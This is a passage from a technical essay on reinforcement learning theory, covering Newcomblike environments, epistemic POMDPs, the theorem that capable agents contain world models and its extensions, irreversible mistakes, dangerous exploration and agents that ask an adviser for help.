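*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies a model that covers such cases even when the rest of the world is not another rational player. In a Newcomblike decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The motivating example is a self-driving car that becomes well known for its caution, so human drivers cut in front of it more often, and a careful manoeuvre is less safe than it would be if nobody expected it.

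One of their examples, Death in Damascus, shows why randomising can be essential. Death has predicted the agent's policy and will go to the city where the agent is likely to be. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 if it meets him. If it stays in Damascus with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with probability p as well, and the agent's expected reward is

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

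The two deterministic policies, "always Damascus" and "always Aleppo", each have value 0. The best policy is p = 1/2, which has value 5. The value of the mixture is not the average of the two deterministic policies' values because the environment responds to the mixture as a whole.

Newcomb's problem, after which the model is named, has a deterministic optimum, but the usual proof still doesn't apply to it. The agent can take one box or two, and a predictor fills the boxes according to the agent's policy. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the expected reward is 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by 5 whatever the policy is. But the policy's value is 5 + 5p, which is greatest when the agent always takes one box. Choosing the better action in each state, as in the MDP proof, would lead the agent to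 always take both boxes, which is the worst policy.

Both examples depend on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's actual choice or only the probability of each option. Bell and colleagues argue that someone with an AI system's source code could work out its probabilities without being able to predict each choice, since the system can at least act pseudo-randomly. If the predictor can foresee the choice, randomising does not protect the agent, and Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can then represent the problem.

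Death in Damascus also prevents many learning agents from settling on a policy. These agents take whichever action currently looks best, except for occasional random exploration that becomes rarer over time. They could settle only on the uniform policy, because under any other policy one city is better than the other, but their rule never produces the uniform policy.

### Not knowing which environment it is

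An agent that sees the full state can still face a POMDP, because it may not know which MDP it is in. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) formalise this for MDPs with unknown parameters in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*. They pair each state with the parameter values and hide those values from the agent. They note that memoryless policies are then not sufficient for optimality, because the history is evidence about the parameters.

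*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to agents that train in some situations and then have to act in new ones. After training, several MDPs may still fit the data. The paper defines an "epistemic POMDP", in which each test run begins by drawing one of these MDPs at random, weighted by its probability given the training data, and the agent isn't told which. If the prior over MDPs is right, a policy's expected reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test time.

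One example is a binary tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level. If it reaches the goal at the bottom, it gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, it returns to the top. There are two equally likely MDPs, one with the goal at the far left and one with the goal at the far right. A deterministic memoryless agent takes the same path every time, so it finds the goal in at most one of them. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top, keeps going in the same direction to the bottom, and flips again if it fails. When the discount factor is close to 1, the best deterministic agent has an expected return of about 1/2, and the randomising agent has one of about 1.

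With ten levels and γ = 0.99, Ghosh and colleagues' formulas give 0.45 for the best deterministic memoryless policy and 0.83 for the best stochastic one. A policy that flips a coin at every level gets only 0.009, since it rarely reaches either end of the bottom row. Randomness is useful only where the agent is uncertain. An agent with memory doesn't need randomness, because it can try the far left first and go to the far right if that fails. This strategy gets about 0.86.

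Ghosh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment. They trained an agent to label clothing in a set of 10,000 images. The agent could guess up to 20 times per image, stopping when it was right, and lost 1 point for each wrong guess. On new images, the trained agent repeated its first wrong guess. Two variants performed just as well in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

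Suppose an image has label A with probability 0.8 and label B with probability 0.2. Always guessing A produces 4 wrong guesses on average, because the one image in five with label B uses up all 20 guesses. Eliminating A after one failure reduces the average to 0.2. The best memoryless policy, with no limit on guesses, chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it guesses A two times in three and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

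These calculations assign a probability to each possible environment. If a theorem is instead about the worst environment in a set, randomising can help even an agent with perfect recall. Suppose that the corridor robot can push only once, its motors never slip, and it succeeds if it pushes toward the charger, which may be on either side. Any deterministic choice fails in one of the two corridors, so its worst-case chance of success is 0, while choosing by a fair coin flip gives a chance of 1/2 in both.

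### "Some optimal policy" and "every competent agent"

Where the assumption is sound, we have proved only that some optimal policy is deterministic, not that all of them are. Ghosh and colleagues first state this correctly, but a page later they write that "the optimal policy in the MDP is always deterministic and Markovian". That is false whenever two actions tie for best, since an agent can mix them in any proportion and still be optimal. The error does little harm in their image task, because each training image has only one correct label.

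The assumption would do more harm in a theorem about what competent agents must be like. Suppose that the corridor robot, which can see its cell number, only has to reach the charger eventually. A robot that always pushes right succeeds with probability 1, but so does one that pushes right 60% of the time and left 40%, so both are optimal. A proof that every successful deterministic robot has some property does not establish that the second robot has it.

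We can replace the second robot with a deterministic one that does at least as well, and this is enough for a theorem about the best achievable value. For example, if no deterministic policy in a finite discounted MDP has a value above 10, then no stochastic policy does either. But the replacement is a different agent, and it may have the property we want to prove even if the original doesn't.

The memoryless robot with the touch sensor visits both ends of the corridor by flipping coins. A robot that does the same without randomising has to remember something, even if only the number of steps it has taken. Replacing the first robot with the second therefore adds the memory that the necessity theorem is meant to establish in every successful robot. A necessity theorem for agents that randomise has to work directly with their action probabilities, as Cifuentes does in extending the world-model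 theorem to stochastic agents.

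## A worked case: the theorem that capable agents contain world models

*General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025. People have cited its theorem well beyond its assumptions, and within a year other researchers had removed several of those assumptions, so it is a good theorem to put through the five tests. The theorem proves only one direction, that an unusual kind of competence implies a world model, although Richens, Abel and colleagues summarized it on their conference poster as "Agents = World models".

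### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. It is also communicating, so the agent can always get back to a state it has left. The agent sees the full state and chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal it is given and the history.

A goal consists of one or more sequences of sub-goals, and the agent achieves it by completing all the sub-goals of any one sequence in order. Each sub-goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the same with the rooms in the other order. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three here.

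Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth n or less, Richens and colleagues show how to compute an estimate p̂ from its policy alone, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 at depth 11 and about 0.056 at depth 201. The bound changes gradually with the failure rate. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases it by only about 26%.

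An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if an observer could compute one from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their theorem still establishes more than the good regulator theorem of 1970. According to them, the earlier theorem shows only that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state.

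The recovered model also can't answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose the corridor robot pushes right and its motors slip. The transition probabilities don't determine whether the motors would also have slipped if it had pushed left, because they give the chance of slipping for each push separately. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even an agent that is optimal on all the goals in the proof need not reveal the answers to such questions.

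### How one action reveals a probability

The proof turns each transition probability into a bet. Suppose we want to know how often a push to the right in cell 3 takes the corridor robot to cell 4. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. If its first push is to the left, it must reach cell 4 at most k times in its next ten pushes to the right from cell 3. If its first push is to the right, it must reach cell 4 more than k times in those ten. The first push only signals the robot's choice and doesn't count as one of the ten. After that, the robot just has to keep returning to cell 3 and pushing right, and the motors determine how many pushes succeed.

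When the motors work 90% of the time, the probability of at most 8 successes is about 0.26 and the probability of at most 9 is about 0.65. An optimal robot therefore bets on "more than k" for every k up to 8, and on "at most k" when k is 9 or 10. An observer who tries each k in turn sees the switch at 9 and estimates p as 9/10. If the motors worked half the time, the switch would come at 5. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always within 1 of p times the number of attempts.

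A suboptimal deterministic agent can bet on the less likely side, but only if the two sides have similar probabilities. With δ = 0.2, the less likely side must be at least 0.8 times as probable as the other. For the robot, it falls below that threshold at both k = 8 and k = 9, so the switch stays at 9. With more attempts, either bet is good enough at more values of k. Richens and colleagues bound the resulting error with a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean.

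The proof requires competence only at these bets, not at every goal of depth n. With ten attempts, the whole corridor takes 550 bets, one for each combination of five starting cells, two actions, five outcomes and eleven values of k.

This makes the theorem less surprising than the slogan that capable agents contain world models. An agent that bets well on how often something happens must in some sense have information about that frequency, but it may not need that information to do well at ordinary tasks. For example, always pushing right is the best way to reach a charger in cell 5, however often the motors slip.

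The model can also leave out rare events. Suppose a transition has probability 0.001 and the agent is optimal. In 100 attempts the transition will most likely never happen, so the agent always bets on the lower side and the observer estimates its probability as 0. The agent's bets would reveal that the event is possible only if they covered at least about 693 attempts. This matters for Richens and colleagues' proposal to extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans for safety.

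The paper's second theorem, on myopic agents, shows why the bets have to extend over several steps. A myopic agent's choices only compare actions with one another. In an environment where every action has the same effect, all of its choices would be equally correct, and the probability of any transition could be anything from 0 to 1. The longer bets avoid this because the probabilities of their two sides add up to 1.

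### Agents that fail some goals completely

The bound is useless if an agent has no chance of achieving some goal that another agent could achieve, because δ is then 1. Real agents are likely to do well on most goals and fail completely on a few. The stability test is whether the conclusion still holds approximately.

Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of data. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its own record and used them to plan. Without using these internal estimates, the researchers then gave the agent bets of depth 10 to 600 and reconstructed the probabilities from its opening actions.

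At every depth, every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the reconstruction still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of data, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onward. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own estimates. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over 100 combinations of state and action, the agent tries each about 100 times, and an estimate from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03 when the true probability is 0.2. So with deeper bets, the method seems to have recovered each agent's internal estimates almost exactly. This is good evidence that the method tolerates serious failures of the competence assumption, but it doesn't show that agents develop world models on their own, because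 the researchers had built one into every agent.

Nayebi later proved a theorem for this situation. He assumes only that the agent's average failure rate over the bets is low, and he allows it to randomise. If δ̄ is the average failure rate and N is the number of attempts in each bet, the average error is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c,

plus a term on the order of 1/N. The constants t and c depend on a margin that the analyst can choose, and one choice gives t ≈ 1.73 and c ≈ 0.67. An average failure rate of 0.02 then adds 0.03 to the bound however long the bets are. Some such term is unavoidable, since an agent with a low average failure rate can still be completely ignorant of a few transitions.

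### Agents that randomise

Extending this necessity theorem to stochastic agents takes a separate proof, because a deterministic replacement may contain a world model that the original agent lacks. For example, an agent that settles every bet by flipping a fair coin has no information about which side of a bet is likelier to win. A deterministic agent that does at least as well in every bet has to choose the likelier side, so it must contain that information.

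The coin-flipping agent also limits what anyone can prove with these bets. If one side has probability F and the other 1 − F, the agent succeeds with probability

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½.

No agent can succeed with a probability above 1, so the coin-flipper always does at least half as well as the best agent. Its failure rate on these bets is therefore at most ½ in every environment, and its choices contain no information about the environment it is in.

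For this reason Cifuentes assumes that δ is below ½. The agent must then favor the likelier side whenever the odds are uneven enough. If F = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, it must succeed with probability at least 0.64, so it must choose the likelier side at least 73% of the time. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference changes from "more than k" to "at most k". This requires knowing how likely the agent is to choose each side, so in practice the observer would have to repeat each bet many times.

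With N attempts, the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

Both papers count depth as the number of sub-goals, but Cifuentes states his bound in terms of attempts, so comparing it with the original bound requires converting attempts to depth. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one, so N attempts have a depth of 2N + 1. At depth 201, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.056 for deterministic agents and 0.087 for stochastic ones. Anyone who mistakenly put 201 into both formulas would get 0.056 and 0.058, and might conclude that randomising makes almost no difference.

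Both bounds are loose here. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution, we find that the deterministic agent must switch at 49, 50 or 51 out of 100, so its error is at most 0.01. The stochastic agent's error can reach 0.03.

The gap between the bounds widens as δ approaches ½, and at δ = 0.49 they are about 0.07 and 0.18. Cifuentes notes that the limit of ½ comes from using goals with two sides. An agent that had to bet on one of three ranges could guarantee only a one-in-three chance of success by guessing, so such goals might reveal something about agents with higher failure rates.

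### Environments that the agent cannot see

Treating the whole history as the state doesn't extend the original theorem to partially observable environments. The environment would no longer be communicating, which the theorem requires, so this approach fails the test of joint compatibility. Cifuentes instead keeps the hidden states, gives the agent only observations of them, and proves that his bound for stochastic agents still holds.

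The proof works even for a robot that can see nothing. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor gives the same reading in every cell, and we offer it the same bet about pushing right from cell 3. After its opening signal, the robot can push left and right at random. It will pass through cell 3 repeatedly and will eventually have pushed right there ten times, although it can't detect this. Each of those pushes succeeds with probability 0.9, as it would for a robot that could see. The two sides of the bet therefore have the same probabilities as before, so an optimal blind robot also switches at k = 9.

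Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains what makes it possible. The goals refer to hidden states, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. The robot must also start with the right information about its motors, because it observes nothing that would indicate how often they slip. The theorem doesn't require that an agent be able to learn this competence, and in this corridor none could. If the goals referred only to observations, a blind robot could act optimally without any information about the corridor. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover from an agent with such goals.

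Moving at random is also optimal only because there is no penalty for delay. The blind robot takes about 100 steps to make its ten pushes, while a robot that can see takes about 20. The difference can be far greater for a lock with two buttons that opens after 40 correct presses in a row, resets after any mistake and relocks by itself. This is a finite, communicating environment, but opening the lock by pressing buttons at random takes more than two trillion presses on average. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

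So he has removed the assumption of full visibility from the theorem, but not the practical difficulty behind it. Real agents with incomplete information have to pursue goals whose success they can check, and do so in a reasonable time. This weakens the defence of the Qwen Team's citation. The extended theorem covers an agent that sees only a terminal screen if the agent is also good at betting, with no time limit, on parts of the machine it never sees.

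Nayebi defines goals in terms of observations instead, and he explains why the original argument then fails. A single observation may fit several hidden states, so the chance of winning a bet is an average over all of them. Different hidden dynamics can therefore produce the same observable results, so competence no longer determines the transition probabilities. He proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions.

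In these tests, the agent carries out a fixed series of actions and bets on what it will observe. It places the bet through a "report bit", an extra output that has no effect on the environment. Nayebi says this is "without loss of generality for necessity results", because any agent can commit itself internally to one of two plans. We can add an extra output to any agent, but doing so must also preserve the theorem's premise that the agent bets well. An agent that is good at its ordinary tasks might still produce useless reports, and its actions can't make up for them, because they are the same whichever way it bets. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that are good at reporting predictions.

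### Goals with only two sequences

The theorem's formal language treats every possible series of successes and failures as a separate sequence, so a bet on 100 attempts has 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences, which he calls goals of width 2, are enough for deterministic agents. In such a goal, the agent bets either that the first r attempts all succeed, which has probability pʳ, or that the first s attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ.

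Suppose p is 0.2 and s is 100. An optimal agent bets on the successes when r is at most 13 and on the failures when r is 14 or more. From this, an observer can infer that p lies between about 0.193 and 0.201. The depth is 201, as in the earlier comparison.

In general, the error is on the order of log N/N if δ is below ½. With a fixed failure rate, the original bound shrinks only as 1/√N, although the original goals already gave an error on the order of 1/N for optimal agents. The new goals do better with imperfect agents because each additional success multiplies one side's probability by p. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.2 could delay its switch only from 14 to 15. In the original bets, increasing k by one near the median changes the odds less and less as N grows, which leaves an imperfect agent more room for error. Richens and colleagues had used almost the same width-2 goals in their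 experiment because the goals were simpler, though they described the error bounds as weaker.

These goals are simple to state, but they require an agent to choose well between extremely unlikely events. At the switch in the example, the robot chooses between events with probabilities of about one in six billion and one in five billion. The failure rate compares the agent with the best achievable result, so the assumption still requires the agent to choose well when even the best agent will almost certainly fail. An agent that learned by trial and error would hardly ever receive a reward for choosing correctly.

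### An agent that does not know which environment it is in

Even with these extensions, the theorem still assumes that the environment is finite, stationary and communicating, and that the agent is not penalized for delay. Recovering the transition probabilities also requires goals that refer to the true states. The theorem concerns an agent in one fixed environment, so a designer could build all the necessary information into the policy. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that could be in any of several environments and must work out from experience which one it is in. The agent sees the current state, stores its history in some form of memory, and chooses actions based only on that memory and its goal.

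Their main theorem concerns two environments that share a bottleneck, a state that every near-optimal policy reaches with probability at least ρ. The good actions at the bottleneck are completely different in the two environments, and each is better than the alternatives by at least some gap g. Suppose that in both environments the agent's value is within ε of the best possible value for that environment. Then the contents of its memory at the bottleneck must differ between them. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is at least

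1 − ε/(ργᵘg) − ε/(ργᵛg),

where the agent reaches the bottleneck after u steps in one environment and v steps in the other.

For example, suppose that a robot passes a sign and then comes to a fork. The charger is to the left in one building and to the right in another, and the sign shows which. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. If the fork is two steps from the start, γ is 0.9 and the robot turns the wrong way 10% of the time, ε is 0.081 and the distance is at least 0.8. If the two buildings were equally likely, someone who could read the robot's memory at the fork could identify the building at least 90% of the time. This is because the robot would turn the same way in both buildings if its memory were the same in both. The argument also holds for stochastic agents, and it doesn't assume that the agent calculates the probability of being in each building.

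This robot needs to remember only one bit, which is much less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the agent's memory is also enough to predict the values of certain "probe" goals, which they define so that each value is an expectation about the next state. If the predictions are accurate to within some error and the probes cover the relevant distinctions closely enough, a decoder can recover approximate transition probabilities from memory. This second theorem is less informative than the first because the added assumption already contains most of its conclusion.

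The experiment used ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with two arms. The agent has to reach the end of a particular arm. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent sees its position and goal but not which version it is in.

An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, although committing to an arm at random would have succeeded half the time. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which kept the agent from committing to an arm at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A memoryless agent that received the version as an input always succeeded. A recurrent network, which has memory, succeeded only 78% of the time even with that input, so some failures of agents with memory probably came from training difficulties rather than missing information.

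The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. The classifier was 48% accurate on the agent's first arrival, no better than chance. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and 50% accurate for the agent without. A second network, trained to predict the next position from memory, cut the error rate at the fork from 46% to 17% for one of the recurrent agents.

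These results fit the idea behind the main theorem, but strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. The best policy for each version turns the correct way on its first arrival at the fork, which is therefore the bottleneck. At that point an agent has no evidence about which version it is in, so its memory can't differ between the two. The theorem therefore implies that no agent in ForkWorld can be near-optimal in both versions. The successful agents found the correct arm by trying one and turning back if necessary, which took extra steps. The theorem constrains only agents that can get their evidence before they reach the bottleneck, as the robot does when it passes the sign.

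## Assuming that the state is visible and that mistakes can be undone

Many theorems about agents cover only MDPs, in which the agent sees the full state. To apply one to an agent with poor sensors, we need to replace the state with something the agent does know. The two standard choices are the agent's whole history and its belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Either one turns a POMDP into an MDP with the same best achievable value. But the new MDP is usually infinite. Many of the same theorems require that the agent can return to states it has left, and in the new MDP this may be impossible.

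### Turning hidden states into visible ones

Suppose the state is the history h. After action a and observation o, the next state is the longer history "h, a, o", and its probability is the probability of o given h and a. The reward for a step is the expected reward given h and a. The Markov condition holds automatically because h already contains everything that happened earlier. The agent could only base its actions on its history to begin with, so its policies and their values are unchanged.

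The belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each hidden state s. If the observation depends only on the new state, the belief after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The corridor robot's touch sensor reads "wall" in cells 1 and 5 and "open" elsewhere. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in cell 2, 3 or 4, and it pushes right. It could then be in cell 3 because it moved there from cell 2, or because it was already there and the motors slipped, so the probability of cell 3 is ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.1 = ⅓. The probability of cell 5 is ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.3. If the sensor then reads "open", cell 5 is impossible, and we divide the other probabilities by their sum, 0.7.

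| | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| After pushing right | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After reading "open" | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0 |
| After pushing right and reading "open" again | 0.008 | 0.158 | 0.833 | 0 |

If the sensor had read "wall" at either point, the robot would have known that it was in cell 5.

Sinha and Mahajan call a summary of the history an information state if it determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. They state that some policy based on an information state does as well as any policy based on the whole history. The belief meets this condition, but a short window of recent events usually doesn't. If the robot remembers only its last action and reading, its memory is "right, open" in both of the last two rows of the table, but the chance that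 another push right will take it to the wall is 0.43 in one case and 0.75 in the other.

### Two assumptions that exclude each other

Suppose a proof begins "without loss of generality, the agent sees the state", justifying this by treating the history as the state, and later assumes that the environment is finite and communicating. Either assumption can be reasonable alone, but the corridor with the touch sensor can't satisfy both.

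If each cell is a state, there are five states and the robot can always go back, but it can't see which state it is in. If each history is a state, the robot can see its state, but there are infinitely many states and none recurs. A theorem that needs a visible state and a finite, communicating environment applies to neither version.

The guarantee that some policy in such an environment reaches any chosen state with probability 1 fails when states are histories. If the robot has already pushed left, no policy can reach the history "right, open". Many learning algorithms fail for a similar reason. They estimate transition probabilities by trying an action repeatedly in the same state, but an agent whose states are histories never returns to the same state.

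Beliefs can recur. If the robot keeps pushing right until it reads "wall", it is certain that it is in cell 5, however often the motors slipped on the way. But the belief MDP may not be communicating even if the original environment is. For example, if the motors never slip, a push from any given cell leads to exactly one cell, so the number of cells the robot might be in can't grow. Once the robot knows where it is, it can never return to the uncertain belief it started with.

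Losing that uncertainty does the robot no harm. Theorists want a communicating environment because no mistake in it is permanent, and we can express that idea in terms of value instead of states. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) uses an earlier definition of a safe environment, in which the best achievable value is the same from every history that can occur. If we measure value by long-run average reward, the corridor is safe, since the robot can always go to the charger and earn 1 per step from then on. This remains true when the states are histories, but a proof that depends on revisiting states would still need a new argument.

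### Planning with beliefs

Even with two hidden states, there is a possible belief for every probability between 0 and 1. According to Badings and colleagues, a computer can find a policy with the highest expected reward for a finite MDP in polynomial time, but the same problem for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly for every POMDP. Limiting the agent's memory makes the problem decidable, but the best policy within the limit may be worse than the best policy overall.

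The undecidability concerns exact answers over an unlimited horizon. With discounting, we can get as close to the best value as we like by planning far enough ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01, so the best 66-step plan comes within 0.01 of the best value. A program could find that plan by checking every possibility, but with two actions and two readings there are about 5 × 10³⁹ histories of that length, which is too many to search. So treating the belief as the state is harmless in a theorem about the best achievable value, but not in one about what an agent can compute.

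The robot also couldn't update its belief without knowing that its motors work 90% of the time. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a learner that doesn't know the environment's dynamics can't calculate its belief state. We can add the unknown dynamics to the hidden state, as Arming and colleagues do. But then the robot needs a prior over the possible dynamics, and we have to assume realizability, meaning that the true dynamics are among them.

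### Two doors

Neither construction makes a permanent mistake reversible. In the standard example, which Sunehag and Hutter trace to earlier work by Hutter, an agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the agent can't come back out of either. The good door is on the left in world A and on the right in world B, and the agent has no evidence about which world it is in.

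Let q be the probability that the agent enters the left door. Nothing differs between the worlds until it enters, so q is the same in both. Its expected share of the achievable reward is at most q in world A and at most 1 − q in world B. These bounds add up to 1, so the agent loses at least half of the achievable reward on average in at least one of the two worlds. Waiting outside only increases the loss. An agent that immediately picks a door by a fair coin flip loses half on average in both worlds, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss.

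The argument holds even if the agent has unlimited memory and computing power and can see exactly where it is. A longer run doesn't help either. Learning theorists usually look for an algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer, but here the average regret stays at ½ or more in one of the worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives another example of the same problem. In one world, one action gives a reward of 1 every time and another leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world the two actions are swapped, so every algorithm has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one world.

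Because this is an impossibility result, it extends to every class of environments that contains both worlds. A guarantee for learners therefore requires excluding such pairs, giving the agent more information, or accepting a weaker conclusion. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) lists the usual approaches. The most common is to assume that the agent can recover from every error, either because someone periodically resets it to the start or because the environment is communicating. Others are to measure regret only from the situation the agent has already reached, to give the agent prior knowledge of which actions are safe, and to let it ask for help.

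Resets make the problem easy. If someone puts the agent back in front of the doors after every round, it can try the left door in the first round and know which one to choose from then on, so over 100 rounds it loses at most one round's reward. Assuming resets is reasonable for training in a simulator, but Kosoy notes that a simulation may not reflect all the details of a task such as surgery or flying a spacecraft. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after training that nobody prepared it for.

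The assumption that an environment is communicating can also be true but of little use. Suppose that an agent behind the bad door has a 0.1% chance at each step of getting out and reaching the good one. Every mistake can then be undone, but undoing one takes 1,000 steps on average. An agent that chooses a door at random loses about 500 steps' reward on average over a million steps, which is negligible. Over 100 steps it loses about 48, close to the 50 it would lose if there were no way out. A guarantee for communicating environments is therefore informative only if the run is much longer than the recovery time.

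Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make a related criticism of ergodicity, their name for the assumption that the environment is communicating. They compare ergodicity with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, so ergodicity fails the stability test.

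### Measuring regret from where the agent is

Sunehag and Hutter prove guarantees without assuming that the state is visible or that mistakes can be undone. In their simplest case, an environment is any deterministic rule that gives the next observation and reward from the history and the action. The agent starts with a finite set of environments that includes the true one. It chooses the pair of environment and policy with the highest value, follows that policy until an observation contradicts the chosen environment, removes every environment that has been ruled out, and chooses again.

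If there are m environments, observations can contradict the agent's choice at most m − 1 times, because they never rule out the true one. Suppose the chosen environment isn't contradicted for a long while. The agent then receives the rewards it expected, and since it chose optimistically, these are at least as good as the best it could have got in the true environment. It can therefore go seriously wrong only shortly before a contradiction. This gives a bound on the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable from its current history:

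(m − 1) × ln[1/(ε(1 − γ))] / (1 − γ).

With ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, there are at most about 414 such steps, however long the agent runs.

The bound grows quickly with the number of environments. If an environment consists of 20 yes-or-no features that never change, there are about a million possible environments and the bound is about 48 million steps. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by having the agent rule out individual laws, each of which predicts one feature. This example has 40 laws, so the bound falls to about 920 steps.

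If this agent tries the left of the two doors and receives 0, it rules out world A and knows that it should have gone right. By then every available action gives a reward of 0, so whatever it does is optimal. It has made only one error by this measure, but it has lost all the reward it could have received. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could satisfy such a bound by destroying itself. They suggest that an agent might first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some possible environment and then choose optimistically among the rest, but here that rules out both doors.

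So we can drop both assumptions if we weaken the conclusion. The resulting theorem shows that the agent learns from what happens to it, but doesn't show that the agent does well unless the environment is safe in the paper's sense.

### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this weaker kind of success can require dangerous exploration. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best achievable from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that such an agent can exist, at least if it has a bounded planning horizon. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any recurring opportunity to cause it.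 In the second case they call the agent incapacitated, because a real-world agent that can't destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

The proof works because the agent has to succeed in so many environments. Suppose a robot has pressed a button ten times to no benefit. One possible environment has matched the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. If the robot never presses the button again, it will do badly in that environment, so it has to press it an eleventh time. The same argument applies to the twelfth press, and so on. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 presses is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

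This proof requires that the true environment never offer the agent rewards close to the maximum forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. The theorem also doesn't show how long the agent will last. It doesn't apply to agents that are willing to leave some possibilities untested. For example, an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior may decide that another experiment isn't worthwhile.

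Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an action that always pays ½ and another that pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterward. The agent gives probability ½ to the possibility that the second action never starts to pay, and ¼ to the possibility that it pays from the start. With γ = 0.9, trying it once at the start has an average value per step of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

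compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and fails, however, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should stop. It may miss a fortune by stopping, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behavior.

Researchers who want safe exploration therefore have to choose a goal other than near-optimal behavior in every computable environment. The result doesn't imply that every learning agent will destroy itself.

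### Asking for help

One such goal is to do as well as an adviser. If the agent facing the two doors can watch someone choose, its evidence differs between the worlds, so the argument that it must lose half the reward no longer applies.

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an adviser, who acts on its behalf while it watches. The adviser must never take an action that reduces the long-run achievable value, and must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal action in each state. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, one of which is true. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows a policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it delegates. At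 the two doors, the door a safe adviser might choose depends on the hypothesis, so the agent delegates once and learns which world it is in.

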